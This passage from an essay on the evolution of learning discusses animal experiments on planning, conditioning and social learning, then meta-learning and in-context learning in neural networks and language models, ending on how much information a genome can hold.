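The mixture need not show a limit on people's ability to plan, because planning gains them very little in this task. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports that simulated model-based players do not earn more in it. The gain is small because the chances of winning stay between 25% and 75%, and the best pictures in the two pairs often have similar chances. In a rough calculation where one wins 60% of the time and the other 50%, the right first choice leads to a win 57% of the time and the wrong one 53%. Someone who finds planning tiring therefore has little reason to do it. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested whether people learn when to plan, and conclude that the demands of the environment guide which strategy they use.

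### Planners with the wrong plan

The task can also classify people as acting from habit when they are planning with a false model. Suppose a player wrongly believes that blue pictures pay well only for someone who reached them through A. After choosing A, landing on blue and winning, this player raises the value of A and chooses it again.

In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) argued that much of the apparent habit in earlier results came from confusions like this. When they gave people more detailed instructions, the choices became mainly model-based, with little or no sign of a simple model-free influence. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a short account of that research, describes simulations in which a player with a wrong model of the task looks like a mixture of planner and habit learner. It also reports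 ample evidence that real participants often form wrong models.

Other experiments show how much planning depends on what people know about the task. In *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022), 21 people were told that their first choice among coloured shapes would affect what came next, but not whether the colour or the shape mattered. As a group they showed a clear effect of reward and no sign of planning. Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) compared the same people before and after an explanation of the task. At first most repeated choices that had been rewarded, and only a minority worked out the structure through experience. The explanation made planning much more common.

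These results don't contradict Hare and Feher da Silva, since people who don't know the task's structure can't plan with it. But they complicate Dennett's tower, which puts the Gregorian creature above the Popperian one, as though people first planned and then learned to plan better with words. In this task, many people plan only after someone has explained the structure to them.

The opposite error is to mistake a learner without a model for a planner. An animal with long training could learn the rule "after a win on blue, choose B" as a habit, using the last win as a signal. Its choices would then match every entry in the model-based column, even though it predicted nothing. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) shows that small changes in the design alter what each strategy predicts, so researchers cannot apply the standard interpretation to every version. This matters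 particularly with mice and rats, which cannot be told the rules and need many sessions. One remedy is to change the transitions from time to time, so that A comes to lead mostly to blue. A fixed rule then fails, and the animal has to keep track of where its choices lead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used a task like this with mice, and reports that a region at the front of the brain predicts which state will come next.

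Even a model-based choice may not involve a test before acting. After an unusual transition and a win, a person could use knowledge of the task to raise the stored value of B, either at once or later during a rest, and then take the option with the higher value at the next choice. The recorded choices would be the same as if the person had tested the options just before choosing. The title of the 2022 experiment with coloured shapes describes a process of this kind. The process still uses a model, but to update values after the last action rather than to test options before the next one, so the image of hypotheses dying in advance fits it rather poorly.

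### Crows, children and falling fruit

A harder test is whether an animal can invent an action after only seeing something happen. Godfrey-Smith takes an example from Michael Tomasello and Josep Call in which the wind moves a branch and fruit falls. An animal capable of classical conditioning could learn to expect fruit whenever the wind blows. A trial-and-error learner could learn to shake branches, but only after shaking one for some other reason. A third animal might see the fruit fall and realise that it could move the branch itself. Godfrey-Smith calls this third animal a Pearlian creature, after Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his theory of cause and intervention.

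In 2014 Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild, a problem with the same structure. The crows learned to use a puzzle box that sometimes gave them food in a way that should have revealed a shortcut, if they understood the cause. The crows could repeat actions that had brought them reward, but they did not take the shortcut, as two-year-old children with equivalent experience did.

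The birds' failure is weaker evidence than a success would be, since they may not have attended to the relevant event, and two-year-olds may find it easier to follow what a human experimenter has set up. Other researchers replied in 2015 that birds of the crow family do invent such interventions, and Taylor's group answered that the evidence was inconclusive. Rooks, for example, have dropped stones into a tube of water to bring a floating worm within reach, which Godfrey-Smith mentions as another possible case. The original study does show that skill with tools is a poor guide to causal understanding, because an animal, even a termite-fishing chimpanzee, may learn an impressive technique by trial and error.

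### Learning without trials

These experiments test whether animals can do more than learn by trial and error. Another question is what kind of learning evolved before it. Godfrey-Smith argued, as part of his criticism of Dennett, that classical conditioning is instructive. He also claims that evolution probably produced classical conditioning before Skinnerian (trial-and-error) learning, and supports this with a 2013 survey of invertebrates by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng.

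The survey found reports of classical conditioning almost everywhere, even in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells. Reports of *instrumental learning*, which Skinner called operant conditioning, were much patchier. Bees, crabs and crickets had shown it, but spiders and wasps had shown only classical conditioning, and nobody had reported instrumental learning in any worm. All the animals that had shown instrumental learning were *bilaterians*, the large group whose bodies have a left and a right side. A 1975 study had reported classical conditioning outside that group, in a sea anemone.

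In these data the instrumental learners are a subset of the classical ones, as they must be if the layers form a ladder. They are scattered across the family tree, so instrumental learning probably evolved several times. Godfrey-Smith suggests that classical conditioning comes first because a strengthened connection between nerve cells is enough for it, whereas an instrumental learner must also register the results of its actions and use them to adjust later behaviour. He is cautious about the gaps, because a survey can list only what researchers have looked for and published.

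He noted that box jellyfish have the most sophisticated behaviour of any animals outside the bilaterians, and that he did not know whether anyone had tested them. Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues reported a test in 2023, in *Associative learning in the box jellyfish Tripedalia cystophora*. This jellyfish is about the size of a fingernail, has 24 eyes and no central brain, and hunts among mangrove roots. The researchers put jellyfish in a round tank whose wall had grey and white stripes, which look like distant roots. At first the animals kept bumping into the wall, but within minutes they stayed farther from it and turned away in time more often. The researchers then removed the clusters that carry the eyes and showed the clusters moving stripes too faint to trigger the signal for a turn. They paired the stripes with a weak electrical pulse that imitated a collision, and after a few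 trials the clusters produced the signal in response to the stripes alone.

The paper classes this as operant conditioning. If so, the 2013 picture needs correcting, because the ability either is older than the split between jellyfish and bilaterians, perhaps 650 to 700 million years ago, or evolved separately on both sides. But the second experiment looks very much like Pavlov's. The pulse triggers a turn without any training, as food triggers salivation, and the stripes come to trigger the turn after being paired with the pulse. The swimming jellyfish are harder to classify because they experienced the consequences of their own actions. Even so, they could have learned that a certain shade of grey predicts a blow, and the turn could be an inborn response to blows.

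Another report from 2023 described classical conditioning in the starlet sea anemone, which strengthens the case that this form of learning is very old. Neither report describes an animal that has instrumental learning without classical conditioning, so the order Godfrey-Smith proposed still stands. However, it is now doubtful that only bilaterians have instrumental learning.

It can be hard to classify learning as either classical or instrumental conditioning. The biologist Björn Brembs has argued that most cases fit either description. A rat that presses more after reward may have learned that the *experience* of pressing predicts food, much as a bell does. Godfrey-Smith replies that an animal could still have one ability without the other. An animal that could not tell good outcomes from bad ones would benefit from knowing which events follow which, because natural selection could already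 have given it a suitable response to each event. Classical conditioning can also be much more complex than Pavlov's version. In one experiment, rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime, and later some of them had lime without sugar. These rats then preferred orange more strongly than rats whose lime had still been sweet, as if they had worked out which flavour had gone with the sugar. Their preference changed without their tasting orange again or trying out any action.

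### Rats that change their minds too fast

Dennett held that the law of effect will not go away. Gallistel argues in *Deconstructing the Law of Effect* that some of the behaviour psychologists most often credit to the law does not come from it.

His case concerns *matching*. A rat has two levers, each of which makes a reward available at random times and holds it until the rat collects it. The rat divides its time between the levers in proportion to the rewards it gets from each, so a lever that supplies two-thirds of the rewards gets about two-thirds of the rat's time. Dividing its time this way is sensible because a reward may be waiting at the poorer lever. If that lever sets up a reward once every 62.5 seconds on average, there is a 62% chance that one is waiting after the rat has been away for a minute.

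On the usual account, rats discover this division by trial and error. They compare the rewards per second spent at each lever, shift towards the better one and stop shifting when the two rates are equal. Gallistel proposes instead that the rule "divide your time in proportion to income" is inborn and never changes, and that the rat learns only what the incomes are.

The two accounts predict different responses to a sudden change in the reward rates. A rat that adjusts by trial and error has to pass through the divisions in between, spending enough time at each to judge it. A rat with a fixed rule can jump to the new division as soon as it has new estimates. Gallistel and colleagues rewarded rats with electrical stimulation of the brain, a reward they never tire of, and switched the rates without a signal at some point in each two-hour session. The ratio might go from 9 to 1 in favour of one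 lever to 9 to 1 in favour of the other. In more than 100 such changes, the rats often completed the shift within five rounds of visits, and sometimes within one. They began to shift about as soon as an ideal statistician could have begun to suspect that the rates had changed.

Gallistel also points out that a rat does not become more likely to leave a lever as its visit goes on. It should if results shaped the visits, because a reward at the other lever becomes more certain the longer the rat stays away. He adds that pigeons and people match even when experimenters have arranged for matching to earn the least.

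This is good evidence against gradual trial and error in a case where nearly everyone had assumed it. The rats had met frequent changes before, though, and may have learned over many sessions to respond to them quickly. The experiment also tested how an animal divides its time between two acts it already performs, not how it comes to press a lever in the first place, which is closer to what Thorndike studied. Gallistel suggests that animals inherit good policies because no individual lives long enough to find them by trial and error. Selection would still have produced these policies, over thousands of generations, while within its own life the animal takes measurements, rather like the surveyor averaging his.

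### If Skinner was wrong, was Darwin?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini drew a much more drastic conclusion from the failings of Skinner's theory. In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), they accept that species descend from common ancestors but reject natural selection as the explanation. They argue that Darwin's theory and Skinner's are virtually the same, since both consist only of a random generator of traits and a filter. In both theories, they say, change is gradual and comes mainly from the environment, and only actual events can cause it. They ask why everyone believes Darwin when hardly anyone still believes Skinner.

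They argue that Skinner's account fails because it lets only actual events affect behavior. A person may decide against cheating on a tax return because of the possibility of prison, even though nobody went to prison. Creatures with minds can respond to what might happen, but evolution cannot lengthen a frog's tongue just because a longer one would catch more flies.

They argue that Skinner's theory is false because the laws he offered for his filter, such as the law of effect, are false. They conclude that Darwin's theory is empty because, on their view, his filter has no laws at all. Suppose two traits always occur together and only one of them helps. A breeder can say which trait he wanted, but they argue that natural selection cannot select *for* one trait and not the other because it has no mind.

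The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad had answered an earlier version of the argument, which Fodor gave in lectures, in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (Harnad, 2009). He replies that "selection" is only a metaphor. Creatures with some inherited traits leave more offspring than others, and this changes which traits the next generation has. If swift foxes happen to have smooth tails, both traits will spread. Biologists can do experiments to find out which one helped, without supposing that evolution knows the answer, just as psychologists can find out whether a pigeon that pecks a green triangle has learned about the colour or the shape. Harnad also treats the breeder as a special case of Darwin's process, in which the environment that determines which organisms reproduce includes a person with preferences.

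He agrees that Skinner's theory and natural selection both combine variation with retention based on consequences, but denies that both must be right or both wrong. A child has about four years to learn a language and, if the linguist Noam Chomsky is right, hears too few informative errors to learn its deepest rules from correction. Evolution has had about four billion years and an immense number of failures, so the same mechanism could be enough for evolution but far from enough for learning a language.

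Harnad has the stronger argument. The experiments on rats support Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's criticism of Skinner, since devaluing a food changes how rats press for it even though pressing has never given them the devalued food, and Gallistel's rats do not change their behaviour gradually. But these findings show that other processes operate alongside reward. They give no reason to doubt that reward also selects, let alone that inherited differences in survival do. The failures of one theory do not carry over to another just because both share a form, such as the replicator equation. Harnad goes too far, though, when he says that Skinnerian reinforcement explains "next to nothing". It may explain little of what people say and do, but it explains a good deal about pigeons in boxes and about the crows that missed the shortcut.

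### A tower that opens into a network

Godfrey-Smith combines the evidence in his diagram. It starts with a tower of three floors, with Darwinian creatures on the first, creatures capable of classical conditioning on the second, and Skinnerian creatures on the third. He calls the second group Humean, after the philosopher David Hume. Above the tower, the diagram branches into routes that can rejoin. An animal might become better at abstraction, causal reasoning, imitation or mapping its surroundings, in no fixed order. Popperian creatures lie farther along some of these routes, most naturally the one through causal reasoning.

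Bees and octopuses show why he gave up the single column, since neither is simply above or below a rat. A bee that has learned to choose the larger of two shapes applies the rule to new pairs. For example, a bee rewarded for picking a 3-centimetre disc over a 2-centimetre one would then pick a 5-centimetre disc over a 3.5-centimetre one, although the 3.5 is closer in size to the disc that was rewarded. Honeybees can also find their way home after disruptions that should defeat simpler methods of navigation, and bees learn from one another, but there is no sign that they reason about causes. Octopuses seem able to find their dens by unfamiliar routes and may have little use for abstraction.

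The diagram can also help us interpret the behaviour of Köhler's chimpanzees. Godfrey-Smith doubts that insight is a single ability. He thinks different animals could produce insightful behaviour through different mixtures of abstraction, causal reasoning and trying things out in thought.

The upper part of the network is provisional because it depends on what animals cannot do, which is hard to establish, and a single unidentified innovation might explain several of the branches. Even the lower layers may be less separate than they look. In 2014 Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler reported that mice trained to fear a smell had children and grandchildren that also responded to it, apparently through chemical changes carried in sperm. If the finding holds up, something an animal learned by classical conditioning can affect what its descendants inherit. Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms could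 not pass on what they learned in this way.

### Learning from one another

Dennett placed learning from others at the top of the tower. Godfrey-Smith gives it a branch of its own, because it appears in animals that are not thought to plan. Red-footed tortoises, which live mostly alone, can learn by watching another tortoise. Stingrays can learn from other stingrays, although their last common ancestor with mammals lived at least 450 million years ago. A report that octopuses can learn from each other is more disputed. Thorndike's chicks, which failed to learn from others, were evidently not typical of all animals.

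The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that much of this needs no special ability. An animal can learn by ordinary association, with other animals as the signals, and evolution may add only a tendency to attend to them. An experiment by Erika Dawson and colleagues in 2013 supports her. Bumblebees that had found sugar where other bees were sitting later chose the colour of flower they had watched other bees visit. Those that had found a bitter liquid in the company of other bees avoided that colour. Copying of this kind is a habit that helps a bee as long as other bees are good signs of food. On this view, the mimics in Rogers's model, and perhaps many in nature, are Skinnerian or Humean creatures in a social setting.

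Human culture seems to involve more, since people routinely learn things none of them could have invented. Two 2024 studies tested whether other animals can do this too.

Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues, in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box that a bee could open only by pushing aside a blue tab, which brought no reward, and then a red one. Bees that had access to the box for up to 24 days never opened it. The researchers trained some bees as demonstrators by adding sugar at the first step and later removing it. When untrained bees then foraged with a demonstrator, 5 out of 15 learned to open the box, though they had never been rewarded for the first step alone.

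*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, by Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues, describes an experiment with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer shut. In three months none of them managed it. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 of the other 64 learned to do it.

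In both the bees' box and the food source with 64 sequences, a correct first step looks just like a wrong one. The extra sugar marked the correct first step, as a click would. For the bees that learned socially, a companion's behaviour apparently served the same purpose by drawing them to the blue tab, and Heyes's explanation may account for much of that. The chimpanzees' task had more steps, and association seems less likely to fully explain how they learned it, but most of them never did.

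"Too hard to invent" also means only that no animal invented the technique in the time available. A larger population or a few more years might have produced a lucky inventor, and one is enough if the others can copy it. In both studies, people devised the technique and arranged for the first animal to learn it. Neither the bees nor the chimpanzees then had to add a step to what they had copied, which is how people developed most of the techniques that no single person could have invented.

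## Learning inside a trained network, 2016 to now

Practice can also make an animal better at learning. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a piece of food. The same object hid the food for a series of trials, and then Harlow brought out two new objects. After practicing on many pairs, the monkeys had to guess only once per pair. If they found food they stayed with that object, and if they didn't they switched to the other. They had slowly learned a way to learn each new pair quickly. Machine-learning researchers call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn, and it may explain how a language model can learn from its input while its weights stay the same.

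### A slow learner that trains a fast one

In 2016 two groups used reinforcement learning to produce this effect in neural networks. Both used *recurrent* networks, which take inputs one at a time and carry some internal activity from each step to the next. This activity, the *hidden state*, works as a short-term memory and changes at every step, even if the weights do not.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, started with *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. A player has 100 pulls to divide between two arms, each of which pays out with a fixed probability that the player does not know. The player has to try both arms enough to find the better one, but each pull of the worse arm is less likely to pay out.

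1. A program set the two probabilities at random and cleared the network's hidden state.
2. The network chose an arm. At the next step its input included the arm it had pulled, the reward and the number of the trial.
3. After 100 pulls the program set up a new problem. Meanwhile, a standard model-free algorithm gradually adjusted the weights to increase total reward.
4. After 20,000 problems the researchers froze the weights and gave the network 300 new problems.

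The frozen network still adapted to each new pair of arms. It lost less reward than two standard hand-designed methods for such problems, but more than the Gittins index, which has the strongest mathematical guarantees of the three. The network performed at chance when the researchers removed the reward from its input.

Two processes learn from reward here. The training algorithm changes the weights over thousands of problems, and the weights determine how the hidden state responds to each win or loss. In effect, the weights store a learning procedure that runs in the hidden state. The researchers also used generate and test themselves, by doing 100 training runs with different settings and publishing scores from the best five. They picked the five using half of the test problems and scored them on the other half, so the scores do not simply reflect lucky picks.

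Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained similar networks and measured the total reward they collected. With ten arms and 100 pulls, random choice earned 49.9 on average, the Gittins index 82.8 and the network 83.5. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The researchers then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it did as well as the index. So the network could carry out the better procedure, but the slow learner had not found it.

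In 2018 Wang's group proposed that brains have a similar arrangement, in which the chemical messenger dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then does the fast learning. Simulations of this process reproduced results from earlier experiments on animals and people, which shows only that a brain could work this way.

### What the frozen network had learned

How the fast learner behaves depends on the problems it was trained on. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on linked arms, where one pays with probability *p* and the other with probability 1 − *p*, so a loss on one arm is a reason to try the other. These networks did better than the original network on linked problems but worse on unlinked ones.

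Another of their experiments had 11 arms and only five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the good arm, so a reward of 0.2 meant arm 2. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm first and then the arm that gave 5. This strategy earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average, whereas trying the ordinary arms one by one until finding the good one earns 11. A learner that only repeated rewarded actions would have no reason to switch from a poor arm to one it had never pulled. Training had shaped the weights according to the law of effect, but the network's choices once the weights were frozen did not follow that law.

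The same group also tried a version of the two-step task. The algorithm that trained the weights was model-free, yet the frozen network's choices had the pattern that psychologists usually take as a sign of model-based learning. Wang and colleagues warned that the pattern has other interpretations. The links between first choices and later states stayed the same throughout training, so the network could have learned a habit that only looks like planning, as an animal might after long training.

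Their version of Harlow's experiment gives better evidence of fast learning. The network had to turn towards one of two photographs, only one of which brought a reward. From the second trial with a new pair, successful networks always chose the rewarded photograph, even though none of the test photographs had appeared in training. With the best design and settings, only 43% of training runs reached this level.

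### Two loops in a language model

Those researchers designed their training problems to teach fast learning. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, was trained only to predict text, but it could also learn from examples in its input. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with an instruction alone, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On a set of trivia questions, it answered 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% correctly, respectively, with no change to its weights. The gap between these conditions was often wider in larger models.

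Brown and colleagues described pretraining as an *outer loop*, which adjusts the weights, and in-context learning as an *inner loop*, which runs while the model processes a single input. They considered their method most similar in structure to RL². Researchers still use this description, for example in *When Context Sticks* (2026).

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) suggests that training a network to predict text pushes it to become a fast learner. Many passages contain small tasks, such as a list of words with translations or a column of sums, and a model can predict the end of the list better if it picks up the pattern from the beginning. The model also receives the right answers as it goes along, because each word it tries to predict then becomes part of its input. Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues did something similar in an earlier method that Wang's group built on, giving a recurrent network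 the correct answer to each step as part of its next input.

In 2022, Stephanie Chan and colleagues tested which features of the training data lead to in-context learning. They trained *transformers*, the kind of network behind GPT-3, in which each position in the input can draw directly on all the earlier ones. Each training sequence contained labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by one that the network had to label. In-context learning appeared when a sequence contained the same character several times, and when the data included many rare characters. With a few common characters, the network stored their labels in its weights instead. When a few characters were common and many were rare, as with words in ordinary text, it could do both.

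An invented name in a novel helps explain this. The name may appear 50 times in one chapter and nowhere else in the training data, so the earlier pages help to predict it far more than the weights can. In-context learning also doesn't depend on size alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places its first appearance at around 100 billion weights, but Chan's far smaller networks showed it too.

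Rare material also has a drawback. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) found that when unusual tasks are relatively frequent in the training data, a model is better at selecting the right task for a prompt unlike those it was trained on, but it generalises worse, especially when it has little data.

### Recognising a task

The simplest account of the inner loop is that the model recognises a task it learned in pretraining. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) gives the example of a prompt with a few English sentences and their Spanish translations. These examples cannot specify how to translate every other sentence, so the model must already know how to translate, and the examples only indicate that it should do so.

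An experiment by Sewon Min and colleagues in 2022 seemed to support this account. They replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones, so that a positive film review might be labeled "negative", and accuracy barely fell. If the model had been learning from the labels, random ones should have lowered accuracy much more.

*The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) assumes that pretraining text is a mixture of many hidden tasks. It proves that a model can then pick up any of these tasks from a limited number of examples, and that the model does so more by identifying the task than by learning it. This is not very surprising, since every task the proof covers was already in the pretraining text.

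In-context learning involves more than recognizing tasks from pretraining. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) tracked how predictions changed as they added examples. The predictions almost always depended on the examples' labels, and models could learn truly new tasks, but they struggled to fully overcome preferences from pretraining. Brown and colleagues had expected such a mixture. They thought GPT-3 must have learned translation in pretraining but probably learned to unscramble words or use invented ones on the spot.

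### Weighing possible tasks

A second account treats the inner loop as Bayesian reasoning. Pretraining gives the model an initial probability for each possible task, and the examples in the prompt revise these probabilities. Suppose a prompt begins with 2 → 4. The rule could be to double the number, square it or add two, and the model can rank these only by how common they were in training. If the next example is 3 → 6, only doubling fits. On this account, recognition is the special case in which every candidate rule appeared in pretraining.

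*Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) tested GPT-3 on problems where it had to predict one number from another. It predicted as well as a standard Bayesian method, or slightly better. When the prompt contained several such problems in a row, GPT-3 did better on the last than on the first, apparently because the earlier problems had shifted its initial expectations toward that kind of problem. The model got better at learning within a single prompt, which amounts to another loop inside the inner one.

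A match in accuracy is weak evidence about mechanism, because many methods can make equally good predictions. How widely a model can apply what it has learned also depends on the rules it trained on. A network trained on ten rules might only compare a new prompt with those ten, or it might have learned a general method that also works for an eleventh. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues that these two solutions are related, at least for linear rules. It argues that a network learns the simple statistics of its training rules before the finer details, and that the general method uses only the simpler part of what the network would need to memorise the rules. A network that has learned little more than the average and spread of the ten rules will therefore treat an eleventh much like the others.

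### Gradient descent without changing the weights

The third account is that a model reading examples does something equivalent to gradient descent. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) called in-context learning "implicit finetuning" and reported that it resembled real fine-tuning in several respects on ordinary language tasks.

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact account of one way that context can act like a change in a network's weights. In a transformer, an *attention* layer combines information from the context with the current word, and the next layer multiplies the result by its weights. Suppose that without context the attention layer passes on 2, and the next layer multiplies it by a weight of 3 to get 6. With the context, attention passes on 2.5, and the result is 7.5. A weight of 3.75 would have given 7.5 without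 the context, so the context has the same effect as adding 0.75 to the weight.

Real layers handle long lists of numbers. If *a* is the list that attention passes on without the context, *δ* is the difference the context makes, and *W* is the table of weights, the smallest change to the weights with the same effect is

Δ*W* = (*Wδ*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Multiplying this by *a* gives *Wδ*, which is what the context added. The model never computes Δ*W* or changes any weights. The equivalent change differs from word to word. If the context moves another word's input from 4 to 4.2, the equivalent weight is 3.15 rather than 3.75.

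In a simplified network with suitable weights, the effect of the examples equals one step of gradient descent. Suppose the hidden rule is *y* = 2*x*, the prompt contains 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the network starts from a multiplier *w* of 0. Half the sum of the squared errors has the gradient

Σ(*wx* − *y*)*x* = (0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2 = −10

With *η* = 0.1, one step raises *w* from 0 to 1. The network now outputs 3 for an input of 3, halfway from 0 to the correct output of 6.

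Calling a computation "gradient descent" may tell us little about how it works. Dherin and colleagues point out that any series of additions to the weights can be written as gradient descent on some suitably chosen error, and that their general result holds even for an untrained network. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a new description of a computation settles what mechanism is at work.

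The experiments are therefore more informative than the equivalence. Dherin and colleagues gave a small trained transformer a series of examples of a linear rule, and separately fine-tuned a copy on the same examples. Error fell similarly in both, and the implicit weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the real ones. This supports the account for networks trained on linear rules. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes much of the theory on in-context learning for assuming training data built to teach the skill, unlike the text real language models learn from.

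More than one of the three accounts can be true. One step of gradient descent can approximate a Bayesian calculation, and a model might recognise some tasks and work out others. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) derive an upper limit on a model's error without addressing the mechanism. The limit depends on the quality of the examples, the ability the model gained in pretraining and how far the new task differs from the pretraining data.

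Some researchers doubt that "learning" is the right word. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, concludes that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition but that models generalise poorly to unseen tasks. In large-scale tests, the choice of model and the wording mattered little once a prompt had enough examples. However, the models relied on regularities in the prompt, which made them sensitive to changes in the kind of data, and their accuracy varied between formally similar tasks. These are good reasons not to trust in-context learning too far, but it still counts as learning, since Thorndike's cats also learned narrowly and a cat that had mastered one box could be helpless in the next.

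### Examples and rewards

A prompt that contains only examples looks like instructive learning. The user supplies the correct answers, so the model does not have to try answers and have them rejected. If the gradient account is right, the examples determine the change directly, as the error does in pretraining. The same holds if the Bayesian account is right, since a model, like the gardener with the slugs and birds, can reweight its possible rules without trying any out.

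The network might still search internally by computing several candidate rules at once and suppressing those that conflict with the examples. That would be a form of generate and test, and Campbell's claim about operation would be true at that level. To show this, researchers would have to find the candidates in the network's activity and show that they are suppressed when they conflict with the examples. Comparing the model's answers with those of a Bayesian method or a fine-tuned copy cannot show this.

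Rewards are different because they score something the learner has done. The network in the bandit experiments pulled an arm, received a result and adjusted its next choice, all with frozen weights. This is generate and test within a single episode, which is why the network performed at chance without the reward in its input. The more a reward reveals, the less the learner has to search. When exactly one of two photographs is right, a single failure identifies it as surely as an example would. In the problem with 11 arms, the payment from the last arm amounted to an instruction. At the food source with 64 sequences, a harmless failure would rule out only one sequence.

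| | What varies | What tests it | What is kept | Who pays for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a bandit network | The network's choices, over thousands of problems | Reward | Weights | The network in training, in lost reward |
| A frozen bandit network | Its choices within one problem | Reward, as part of its input | The hidden state, until the next problem | The same network, in lost reward |
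| A language model given examples | No visible trials | Nothing, unless there is a hidden search | The effect of the examples, while they remain in the input | Whoever found the answers, and the user if the model gets the rule wrong |

A language model whose prompt includes scores may not act like the bandit network. Wang and colleagues trained their network to collect reward, whereas pretraining teaches a model to predict text. If a prompt records a gambler who keeps returning to a losing machine, the most likely continuation is that the gambler loses again. A model that only predicts text might continue the mistake, even if it could work out from the scores which machine was better. Whether a language model uses the scores to choose well depends on what else its training has taught it.

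When the context ends, nothing from it remains in the weights. Users can supply the same text again, but the model has to process it afresh. Dherin and colleagues tested a way to make the context's effect last. Because the equivalent weight change differs from one query to another, they combined the changes for up to 100 queries into a single fixed one, which they call a "thought patch". In a small transformer trained on linear rules, the patched network without the context came close to the original network with it, even for new queries. The approximation improved as they used more queries. The network does not compute or install the patch itself.

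### Learning at several speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. Such a model has only what it learned in training and what is in its current input. In the paper's analysis, a transformer's parts run at two extreme speeds. Attention responds afresh to every input, while the weights of the layers that store most long-term knowledge stop changing after training.

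Behrouz and colleagues describe a model and its training procedure as a set of nested optimisation problems. Each problem has its own stream of information and its own rate of change. Pretraining is the outermost problem, and the innermost ones respond to single words. The training procedure also contains nested problems. In *momentum*, a common addition to gradient descent, the program keeps a running average of recent gradients and uses it to set the next step. Behrouz and colleagues treat this average as a small memory that learns from gradients, much as the network learns from text. They also argue that pretraining is itself a form of in-context learning, with the entire training data as the context.

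This last claim is a useful reminder that "training" and "use" are only names for two speeds at which a system can change. But it obscures the fact that pretraining leaves lasting changes in the weights, while reading a prompt does not. Hope, the researchers' own design, is meant to narrow that difference by adding intermediate speeds. Some parts of its memory change often and lose information quickly, while others change rarely and retain it longer. If a fast part loses something, the slower parts may allow the system to recover some of it. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on tasks such as learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar texts.

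Nested Learning resembles Campbell's ten levels in that slow processes shape faster ones. However, Campbell thought that every level contained a blind search, while in Nested Learning each level fits itself to its own data, mostly by gradient descent. One learning process can therefore produce another, which can produce a third, without any of them trying out variants and rejecting the failures.

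Campbell recognised that a system has to preserve what it has found while it changes, and learning at intermediate speeds would also bring back this problem. A current model that picks up a false rule from a badly chosen example loses it when the context ends. A model that stored what it read would need a way to decide which lessons to keep, and a wrong decision would affect every later user.

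## Whether pretraining resembles evolution, learning or cultural inheritance, 2019 to now

In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". He argues that animals do not learn skills such as running from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within an hour of birth because evolution has already prepared its brain. If a foal started with random muscle twitches, like an untrained reinforcement learner, it would not learn to run that quickly. A neural network also needs some preparation before it can learn much from reward, and since nobody can rerun evolution, engineers train it to predict text.

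Other writers compare pretraining, the largest stage of a language model's training, with the learning an animal does during its life or with the way people inherit knowledge from earlier generations. Each comparison puts pretraining on a different floor of Dennett's tower.

### What fits in a genome

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued for inborn ability in "A Critique of Pure Learning" (2019). According to "Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence" (2024), he noted that animals' nervous systems start with strong biases, which are compressed evolutionary knowledge and guide what the animals learn.

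The human genome is too small to list a brain's connections, so it must specify rules by which a brain grows and learns. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each with four possible values, so each takes 2 bits to record. That makes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes (GB), enough for the text of about 750 long books. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes puts the number of synapses, the connections between nerve cells, at over 100 trillion in the neocortex alone. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities about as broad as a person's.) Storing a single bit for each synapse would take almost 17,000 times the capacity of the genome.

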